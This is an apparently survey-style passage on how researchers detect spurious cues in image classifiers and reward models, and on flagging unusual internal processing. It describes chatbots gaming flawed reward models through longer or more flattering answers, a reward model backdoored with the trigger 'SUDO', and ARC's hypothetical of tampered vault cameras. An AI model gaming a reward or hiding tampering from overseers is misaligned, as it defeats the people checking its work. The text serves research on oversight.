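The researchers already knew about the tag by then, so SpRAy's more impressive result was exposing a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one. The network only accepts square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognize airplanes. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy showed that the airplane heatmaps fell into very distinct groups, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Nobody had been looking for this cue, but a person still had to recognize what the heatmaps in the group had in common.

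### The cues in Waterbirds and chest X-rays

Much of the later work uses Waterbirds, a dataset that sorts bird species into landbirds and waterbirds. The intended feature is the bird, and the spurious cue is the background, because most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The dataset includes some birds on the opposite background, so researchers can measure worst-group accuracy.

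In chest X-rays, the cues come from how hospitals work. *ExSum* (2022) describes a COVID-19 dataset in which most of the positive images came from one hospital that specialized in pneumonia and were watermarked with its name. *Detecting shortcuts in medical images* (2023) provides labels showing which images of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, contain a chest drain. Doctors insert the drain as a treatment, after they have made the diagnosis.

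Some of these cues are easier to spot on a heatmap than others. A hospital's name is usually away from the lungs, so a bright spot there looks wrong at once. A drain goes into the chest, close to the disease, so a heatmap that is bright there could look reasonable. Other cues may have no clear location. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift* (Yang et al., 2023) investigated whether X-ray classifiers use patients' demographic information, which can't be marked at a particular spot on an image.

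### Ranking images by the units they activate

Another check involves examining a network's internal units and trying to name the concept each one detects. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, did this for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find such a network's units easier to interpret.

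For each class, researchers selected the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's score. People looked at the five images that activated each unit most strongly, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to activate the unit even more. They marked the unit as *core* or *spurious* for that class. For example, a unit that detects flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. People marked 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs as spurious, spread over 357 classes.

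Labels based on the strongest examples can mislead, as they did for the classifier of squares and ovals. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether each unit's heatmaps highlighted the same thing across the top fifth of images in the class, and 95.3% of the pairs passed. They also looked at the images that activated a unit least, but not at those in the middle of the range. On Waterbirds, some units responded only to the background, and the waterbirds that activated them least were the ones on land.

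Once people have marked the units, software can score any image $x$ of class $c$ by how strongly it activates the spurious ones:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of units marked spurious for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are that activation's mean and standard deviation over the class. For otters, the spurious cue is water, so the highest-ranked images show otters in water and the lowest-ranked show otters on land.

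The researchers then measured how accurate 89 models were on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images of each class. Every model did worse on the lowest-ranked images, by about 10 to 30%. The difference for a single class is a rough estimate, since each image counts for ten percentage points of accuracy, but the overall result is based on 3,570 images at each end of the ranking.

The gap is good evidence that the cues matter, but some of it could have other causes. An otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or partly hidden, which would make it harder to recognize even for a model that ignored water. The units also came from one network, and the 89 models are different networks. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data pick up the same biases. In support of this, classes with large gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in another, with an average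 correlation of 0.69.

In 15.7% of the classes the gap was reversed, so models did worse when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on images that showed a lot of the car, presumably because models labeled them as cars. Some of these reversals come from problems with the labels. In the five classes with the largest reversed gaps, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. Since a cue can help on some images and hurt on others, a gap near zero doesn't show that a model ignores it.

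### Planting a cue to test the check

With natural photographs, nobody knows for certain which cues a model uses, so it is hard to measure how often a check is right. Researchers can get around this by adding a cue to the training images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added three cues to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. They paired each cue with one class, such as hands of children before puberty.

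To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% did and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. Then they compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays, with the ideal heatmap highlighting only the tag:

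| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's heatmap with the tag present, against the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's heatmap with the tag present, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models' heatmaps on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a considerable extent when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient heatmap was even closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from blank parts of the heatmaps, but a bright tag is still weak evidence of reliance. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

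The last row is meant to represent a user who doesn't know about the cue and sees only images without it. A high score means the two models' heatmaps look alike, so nothing would warn the user. Only guided backpropagation scored high. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the other methods fail, which doesn't follow from these scores alone. But a low score wouldn't help the user much, since someone with only one model has no normal model to compare it with.

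An experiment with 200 people provides better evidence. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some were told about possible spurious cues and others were not. In both groups, the median rating for a model that relied on spurious cues was 4 when participants saw no explanation of its decisions and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Participants clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, only when they had been told about the cues and used a method called TCAV.

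TCAV tests how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user supplies, usually as a set of example images. When the researchers tested for them, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. However, TCAV won't reveal a hospital tag that nobody thinks to test for.

This seems to conflict with the discovery of the source tag on horse pictures, which nobody had expected either. One difference is that Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at pictures that contained the tag, while the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' test for unknown cues came from images without the cue, so they could not highlight it. When a cue appears in every training image of a class, anyone who checks those images will at least be looking at pictures that contain it.

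### Which heatmaps passed on X-rays

Sun and colleagues tested that more favorable situation. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added one of three cues to between 0 and 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted strip covering the bottom of the image. The test images contained the cue at the same rate, so relying on it improved the score. When every positive image had the cue, the classifiers' test scores were almost perfect.

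The study compared six methods, five of them applied to an ordinary network. The main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels a heatmap rated most important. It was calculated only for images where adding or removing the cue changed the classifier's answer, which showed that the classifier was relying on the cue.

Of the five methods for ordinary networks, SHAP did best. SHAP estimates how much each region of the image contributes by hiding regions in different combinations. It was very good at finding the tag but not the vertical lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one region and long thin lines don't. Gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the cue, which fits the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues found. A test that includes only flawed models can therefore make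 guided backpropagation look like the best method.

The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a map of the evidence for each disease and then bases its decision on those maps alone. It can't be used to explain an existing network, so someone who already has an ordinary one would have to replace it to get this benefit. Sun and colleagues also knew where the cue was when they scored the heatmaps. They did not test whether a doctor would notice it, and they regard experiments with people as the ultimate test.

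A test on text gave similarly mixed results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a Google experiment that added two nonsense words to movie reviews and made their order determine the label. The researchers then checked whether four methods ranked those two words the most important. The simplest method, based on the size of the gradient, had a precision of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.31 for the gradient multiplied by the input. A method that worked for one model did not always work for another, so the ranking can't be carried over to X-rays.

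### Following a planted cue through the layers

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) used a planted cue to test a check on internal activations. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs on images where most cats had a red patch and most dogs had a blue one. The network was 96.5% accurate on images patched the same way but 54% accurate when the patch colors were random, so it had learned little about the animals.

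They sorted the activations at each of four layers into two or three clusters. An image's *cluster path* is the list of clusters it falls into, such as 0→1→1→1. Three paths covered nearly all of the 10,000 images they analyzed. On the path with mostly dogs, 4,576 of 4,578 images had a blue patch and 4,526 showed a dog, so the path matches the patch color slightly more closely than it matches the animal. One of the other two paths had mixed patch colors and about as many cats as dogs.

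The 52 cats on the dog path show that the network sorts by color. If every dog had had a blue patch and every cat a red one, this check, like a probe, could not have distinguished sorting by color from sorting by animal. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also describe the paths as correlational. The paths show what the activations encode, while the evidence that the network relied on the patch came from the test with random colors.

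### Reading cues from the weights

The checks so far depend on someone noticing a cue in a picture. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes BEE, a method that produces a list of named cues from a classifier's weights. BEE is meant for data with no counterexamples, which is the hard case for an overseer.

BEE uses a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to represent images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space. A photograph of a fire truck and the phrase "fire truck" end up close together. The method works as follows:

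1. Add a final layer with one set of weights per class, and start each set at CLIP's representation of the class name.
2. Train that layer on the labeled images. Its weights move toward whatever helps to predict the class.
3. Use another model to write captions for the training images and extract phrases from them. Remove any phrase that names or is related to a class.
4. Score each remaining phrase by how close it is to each class's trained weights, and keep the phrases that stand out.

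The score for phrase $c$ and class $k$ is

$$s_k(c) = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c)$$

where $w_k$ is the class's trained weights and $M(c)$ is CLIP's representation of the phrase. Subtracting the lowest match with any class removes phrases that fit every class equally well. For Waterbirds, the list included "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds, and "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds.

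For ImageNet's "fire truck" class, BEE listed "firemen" as a cue. To test whether such cues mattered, Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same kind of animal with a cue from BEE's list, then checked the pictures by hand.

| Animal and cue | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue | Wrong answer predicted by BEE, with the cue |
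|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl with firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog with a man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog with shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The peafowl result is striking because the classifier nearly always gave the wrong answer that BEE had predicted, although no fire truck was in the picture. The Bernese mountain dog result is less clear because the classifier gave about half of the pictures some other wrong label, so the pasta or the general clutter may account for much of the drop. Three chosen examples can't show how many of the phrases on BEE's lists have effects this large. In a test on written X-ray reports, adding the listed phrase "chest examination" to every report changed the detection rates for healthy and unhealthy cases by only about two percentage points.

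The score uses the final weights, not how far they moved during training, so a high score might partly reflect what CLIP already associated with fire trucks. "Firemen" was probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's space from the start. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate these earlier associations from the effect of the training data. As evidence that the training data contributes, they show that ImageNet classifiers unrelated to CLIP made mistakes on the same pictures. With firemen present, a ResNet-50 recognized 30.1% of the peafowl and a large vision transformer recognized 55.9%.

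BEE was also tested on Waterbirds after every bird on the "wrong" background was removed. A training penalty based on BEE's list raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 57.9%, while one based on random unrelated phrases raised it to 46.6%. So BEE can find useful cues without counterexamples, at least when a caption would mention them. It might miss cues such as a hospital's scanner settings or a blurred background.

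### When the cue overlaps the object

A heatmap can separate a source tag from a horse because they occupy different pixels, but it is much less useful when the intended feature and the cue are in the same place. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) studied this with two classifiers that detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, a ResNet-50 with 99.70% accuracy and a vision transformer with 99.17%.

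The Detect method uses an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control a single trait of a face. Detect generates a face, uses gradients to find the settings that the classifier is most sensitive to, and changes them one at a time. If the classifier's score for its answer falls by more than 40%, a vision-language model compares the two faces to check whether the eyeglasses changed. If only the eyebrows changed, for example, Detect counts the setting as spurious. Like the rewritten sentences in UNMASK, these edits need no new labels.

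Of the settings that strongly affected the ResNet, 65% changed the eyeglasses themselves, compared with 41% for the vision transformer. The ResNet's spurious traits included eyebrow height and clothing, while the vision transformer's were more often face width and lighting. The two models differ in accuracy by half a percentage point, so no one could have inferred this difference from their scores.

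The percentages count settings rather than mistakes, and the score can fall a lot without changing the answer. The generator's settings aren't perfectly separate, so changing the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses. Detect also counted the style of the frames as a spurious trait for the ResNet, but frame style is a property of the glasses, and someone could reasonably argue that an eyeglasses detector should respond to it.

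Chen and colleagues also ran their own version of SpRAy on these classifiers. It suggested nine groups of heatmaps, but the groups overlapped, and several highlighted the area around the eyes. Nobody can tell from such a heatmap whether the classifier responds to the glasses or to the eyebrows just above them. SpRAy worked on the horse and airplane images because the cues there were at the edges of the picture.

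Even when a check finds exactly the pixels a classifier relies on, a person may be unable to name the pattern in them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues took small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and removed the pixels that mattered least to a classifier until only 5% were left. The remaining pixels looked meaningless to people, but classifiers identified these images about as accurately as the full ones, and with slightly more confidence. New classifiers trained only on such pixels did nearly as well on test images, so the pixels do carry information about the classes.

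The pattern differed for each classifier. One network was 94.8% accurate on the pixels selected for it, but a network of the same design trained from a different random start was only 25.8% accurate on them. As with the models that answered medical questions without the images, this doesn't prove that the networks rely on such scattered pixels when they have the whole picture. But if they do, BEE would have no phrase to list, and a person asked to mark a unit as core or spurious couldn't decide.

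## What internal checks found in reward models

A *reward model* is a language model that developers train to score answers the way people would. They then use its scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. If the reward model relies on the wrong cue, this training can make the other model produce more and more answers that contain the cue. A flawed reward model can therefore do more damage than an image classifier that relies on firemen to recognize fire trucks, which makes mistakes only on the pictures people give it.

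### Learning a score from pairs of answers

To build a reward model, developers usually start with a model that can already predict text. They replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They also collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with people's judgments of which answer is better. Training then minimizes the *Bradley-Terry loss*:

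$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward. The function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that people prefer the first answer. If the rewards are equal, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so a reward of −7 isn't bad in itself.

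A reward model's training loss falls whenever the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever property of the answers causes this. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, gives length as an example. If 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a reward model can rank 80% of the pairs correctly just by counting tokens.

Rewarding length might be tolerable in a reward model that only ranks existing answers, but a chatbot trained to get high scores can raise them by writing more, which is easier than writing better. Its answers then gradually get longer without getting better, even if the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the original pairs. Researchers have deliberately trained a language model to please reward models, as a test for auditors.

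### Politeness, concessions and web addresses

In an early study of this kind, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. It had learned from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers and studied the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest gaps in reward.

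They first estimated every feature's effect with attribution patching, averaging the gradient over four points. They then ablated only the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate all of them. The results therefore show what the model relied on.

Some of the features had little to do with the quality of an answer. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. So did conceding that the user was right and the assistant was wrong, which also worked on three other factual questions. The model penalized "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses. An answer with a made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. In one example, ablating the feature for "I don't know" raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. That increase of 1.23 was close to the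 average gap of 1.36 between preferred and rejected answers in the model's training data, though this example was among those where the feature had the largest effect. Many other features looked sensible, such as those for staying on topic and using correct grammar.

Ablating these features did not fully close the gaps in reward. Removing three features for conceding to the user lowered the inflated reward, but not to its original level, and removing the five strongest features for web addresses left much of that penalty in place. Other features probably account for some of the remaining effect. For repeated text, a second feature responded to the punctuation after a repetition, and removing both features worked better than removing one. The edits also changed other things that affected the reward, including punctuation.

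A commenter on the study traced the penalty on web addresses to the training pairs. The string "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. On those 1,139 pairs, always choosing the answer without a web address would be right 83% of the time. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, so always avoiding that phrase would be right only 58% of the time.

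These counts explain how the model could have learned the cue, but not what it does with the 199 pairs where the cue points the wrong way. The commenter noted that other features might outweigh the penalty in those pairs, or the model might get them wrong. Running the same ablations on those pairs would help settle which happens.

Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring and low-scoring answers, then editing a few to test a guess, would have revealed the same cues. The commenter said AI companies already do this and find strong cues such as length. Riggs replied that features help isolate an effect, because an edit can change several things at once. For example, shortening an answer might also remove its final punctuation. That is an advantage, but the study did not compare the two approaches, and a careful reader could probably have spotted most of these cues without an SAE.

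The edited answers were also unlike those in the training data. Riggs agreed that the assistant in those conversations had probably never said "Thank you. No problem!", so the reward model may judge ordinary answers more sensibly. This objection would be more serious for a classifier that will only see ordinary inputs than it is for a reward model, because a chatbot in training can produce strange answers if they score well. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for drifting far from its original way of writing, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Riggs also expected more capable reward models to have fewer such faults.

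### Features that go with safe answers

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety-related features in two smaller reward models, which they had trained on about 102,000 pairs. For each SAE feature $i$, they added up its strength over the preferred answers ($h_i^+$) and over the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 features rated 5.

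These scores show only a correlation, and the feature labels may be imprecise. GPT-4o labelled the top-ranked feature as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, yet the feature scored +0.59, which means it was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals.

Shi and colleagues tested the features by changing the training data. They used the 32 features to score every pair, reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. These are the results for the model with 1 billion parameters, on standard tests of how well a reward model ranks answers:

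| How they chose 5% of the pairs to reverse | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By the safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores had the opposite effect, raising safety accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for deleting pairs at random. So the features identify the pairs that teach a reward model about safety. But the experiment changed the data, not the features inside a model, so it doesn't show that the original reward model relied on those 32 features to score answers.

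The method is also poorly suited to finding spurious cues because it uses GPT-4o's ratings to discard any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers but is unrelated to safety. An auditor would want to look at those features first.

### A reward model with readable weights

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose last step anyone can inspect. They cut a language model off halfway through, passed the activation at the answer's last token through an SAE, and calculated the reward as a weighted sum of the SAE features:

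$$r(x, y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight learned from the preference pairs. Setting a feature to zero changes the reward by exactly $-z_i w_i$, so there is no need to estimate indirect effects at this layer. Like Attri-Net for chest X-rays, SARM can't be used to explain an existing reward model, but its readability did not seem to make it less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model almost twice its size. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

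The weights mostly look reasonable. Features labeled as harmful advice and offensive language have negative weights, and features labeled as calculations and ethical considerations have positive weights. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, scores rose for safe answers to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for other answers.

A feature's weight shows how it affects the reward, but people still have to know what the feature represents. GPT-4o wrote the labels after reading examples that activated each feature. One of the three examples shown for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," which has nothing to do with ethics. The feature may partly respond to polite endings, a cue similar to the one Riggs and Brinkmann found. Adding the same polite sentence to a range of answers and measuring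 $z_i$ would be an easy way to test this. The layers before the SAE also keep learning from the preference pairs, so they could mix a spurious cue into a feature with a label that sounds legitimate.

### Small changes that reverse a ranking

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for small changes that make a reward model reverse a correct ranking. The researchers tested four reward models and altered pairs of answers in three ways:

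- GPT-4o reworded the parts of both answers that most affected the score, and repeated this until the ranking flipped.
- They added a warning that the answer might be harmful to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one.
- For one model, which had learned from deliberately corrupted data, they added the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompt.

A reversed ranking is a fault only if people would still prefer the same answer. They clearly would in the case of the trigger word, but this is less clear for some of the rewordings. One rewording turned a serious reply to a user who drank to feel better into a breezier one that began with "Wow".

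The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones using the reward model's activations. For one model and the same Anthropic conversations, the classifier correctly classified 50.9% of reworded pairs when it used raw activations and 94.6% when it used SAE features. This is a much bigger advantage than Kantamneni and colleagues found when they compared SAEs with ordinary probes. One reason may be that the researchers averaged over all the tokens in an answer. An SAE separates the features at each token before the averaging, so it can preserve differences that cancel out when raw activations are averaged.

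To test whether the models relied on the information that the classifier found in their activations, the researchers suppressed the SAE features that the alterations had made more active, then let the rest of the model run. For the trigger word, this restored the right ranking in 95.1% of the pairs from the Anthropic data, which is good evidence that the corrupted model relied on those features. For reworded answers, suppression restored only 26% to 44% of the rankings across the four models, and it reversed some rankings that had been correct before any alteration. Those models' sensitivity to wording was apparently not concentrated in a few features.

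A second method learns a correction from the SAE features and adds it to the reward model's score. It seemed to work better on answers with added sentences, restoring 81% to 100% of the rankings on the same data. The correction may be useful in practice, but it leaves the original calculation unchanged, so it doesn't show what the reward model relied on.

### Scores for the steps of a solution

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In mathematics, developers can use one to guide another model by generating several possible next steps and keeping the highest-scoring one. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that this raised the accuracy of standard mathematical models by up to 75% in relative terms. It did not help reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and lowered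 their accuracy by up to 14%.

To find out why, the researchers trained probes on each layer of the process reward model to predict its final score. With text from standard models, the probes failed in the early layers and improved only in the second half of the network. With text from reasoning models, the probes explained more than 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer on. The researchers also found 50 SAE features that were more active on text from reasoning models. Forty of them responded to patterns such as spacing, punctuation and special characters, and only ten to mathematical content or the way people discuss it.

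Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the process reward model relies on superficial style, but their internal evidence is only correlational. They selected the 50 features for distinguishing two kinds of text, not for affecting the score. If the texts differ mainly in formatting, this search will find mostly formatting features, even if formatting has no effect on the model's scores. The probe results are more suggestive because they involve the score itself, but a surface property can predict a score without causing it. The researchers did not test whether ablating the 40 features changes the scores.

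In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on two process reward models. They labeled solution steps that were mathematically wrong but had high scores. In one such step, $x$ was at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the step still scored 0.973. They then looked for SAE features whose strength differed between these steps and all the others. To remove a feature's influence, they set it to each of a range of typical values, ran the rest of the model each time and averaged the resulting scores, giving more weight to common values.

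Using the adjusted scores to choose steps raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on another. Adjusting random features had almost no effect on the scores, so the models did rely on the features Song and colleagues selected. But the adjustment lowered the scores of wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average. With a reduction of that size, the impossible step would still score about 0.93, so most of its high score remains unexplained. The method also needs someone who can recognize wrong steps, which an overseer may not be able to do on harder problems.

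Another study changed the text that reward models read and left their internals alone. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a small language model write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and used a reward model to choose one. These are the average accuracies on four benchmarks:

| What the reward model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8% |
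| Question and solution | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0% |

When the question was removed, the reward model still provided about 70% of its usual benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent more than whether it answers the question. But solutions often restate the question, so a reward model may be able to work without the question and still use it when it is included. The last row suggests this happens, because giving the reward model the wrong question eliminated the benefit. Changing the numbers in a question also affected the scores more than removing the question, as we'd expect if the reward model compares the question with the solution. These tests show that the reward model is sensitive to the question, but they don't identify the internal features responsible.

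### Training on ties

A reward model learns its cues from the preference pairs, so another option is to add pairs that discourage it from using those cues. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same kind of loss as reward model training, with a score based on the probability the chatbot assigns to each answer.

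They first show how the chatbot can learn a spurious cue even if the better answer always wins and the data are unlimited. Suppose the score depends only on quality and length. Let $q$ and $\ell$ be the differences in quality and length between the preferred answer and the rejected one. As long as training changes the scores only slightly, the weight on length is

$$\theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}[q\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}[q\ell]^2}$$

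where $\beta$ is a setting that limits how far training moves the chatbot. Suppose $q$ is 1 in half of the pairs and 3 in the other half, and the preferred answer is longer in 80% of each half ($\ell = 1$, otherwise −1). In units of $2/\beta$, the weight on length is then 0.17 and the weight on quality is 0.36. This ranks every training pair correctly. But if one answer is longer by 1 and the other is better by less than 0.47, the longer answer gets the higher score.

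More data of the same kind won't change these averages, so it won't change the weights. This conclusion depends on the assumption of small changes. With much longer training on these pairs, the exact loss would shift almost all the weight to quality. The weight on length would also disappear if people's choices exactly followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities based on quality alone. Still, neural networks showed the same problem in experiments. When Moya and colleagues reversed the correlations at test time, accuracy was about 25% whether they had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

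Their remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of equally good answers and randomly labels one answer in each pair the winner. The answers in a tie don't differ in quality, so any difference in score comes from something else. Because the labels are random, the loss on ties is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training reduces the weight on whatever made them differ. In the example above, adding one tie for every ordinary pair, where the tied answers differ in length by 1, cuts the weight on length from 0.17 to 0.07 and slightly raises the weight on quality.

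Moya and colleagues also tested this on a small language model that had to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the age of the building, matched it almost perfectly in training. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, gives these results:

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
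|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so the larger gain in the last row can't come from extra data alone.

Tie training weakens a cue's influence even if nobody has named the cue, as long as some of the tied answers happen to differ in it. This is an advantage over SHIFT, which requires a person to recognize each unwanted feature, and over methods that penalize reliance on a known cue, which researchers have used to reduce sycophancy.

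Some ties help much more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then chose the ties to which it gave the most unequal scores. Accuracy on the hotel task with reversed correlations was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. In a second task, where the cue was the number of emojis in an answer, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Another method, which used the model's gradients to predict how much each tie would help, needed more computation but did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. The scores alone were enough here because a model that scores two equally good answers differently is relying on something irrelevant.

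In both tasks, the researchers knew the cue and could make ties by changing it. With ordinary answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good, and the cue may influence that judgment too. A commenter on the post raised the case of a judge who can only see whether an answer looks good. The reply conceded that tie training can't make a model's judgments better than the most careful judgment available. It can only reduce reliance on cues that fool a hasty judge but not a careful one.

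## Flagging unusual processing without naming the cue

Most of the checks so far require a person to recognize the cue, such as a source tag on a photograph or an SAE feature for web addresses. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* skips that step. Researchers record how a model processes examples they trust, then flag any new output that the model seems to have produced differently. This doesn't identify the cue, but it can show an overseer which outputs to investigate.

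### The diamond in the vault

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that is very good at predicting what cameras in a vault containing a diamond will show over the next hour. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Suppose someone uses the model to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. The model may predict that the cameras will show a diamond because the plan keeps it safe, or because the plan lets a thief take it and tamper with the cameras. The predicted images would look the same in both cases.

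ARC suggests starting with situations in which nobody tampers with anything. In these, the model predicts an image of a diamond because light keeps reflecting off a diamond that hasn't moved. If researchers could explain how this prediction arises inside the model, they could check whether the same explanation covers a new prediction. It wouldn't cover a case where a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but only because the thief made the fake reflect light the same way.

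Flagging unusual processing differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A model can process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way.

ARC admitted that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation". The detectors researchers have built use simpler substitutes, such as statistics about activations.

### A Gaussian fitted to activations

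The simplest detector treats the activations on the trusted examples as a cloud of points and measures how far a new activation is from its center. Researchers fit a Gaussian, or bell curve in many dimensions, to the trusted activations and calculate the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new activation, $\mu$ is the average trusted activation, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted examples hardly vary.

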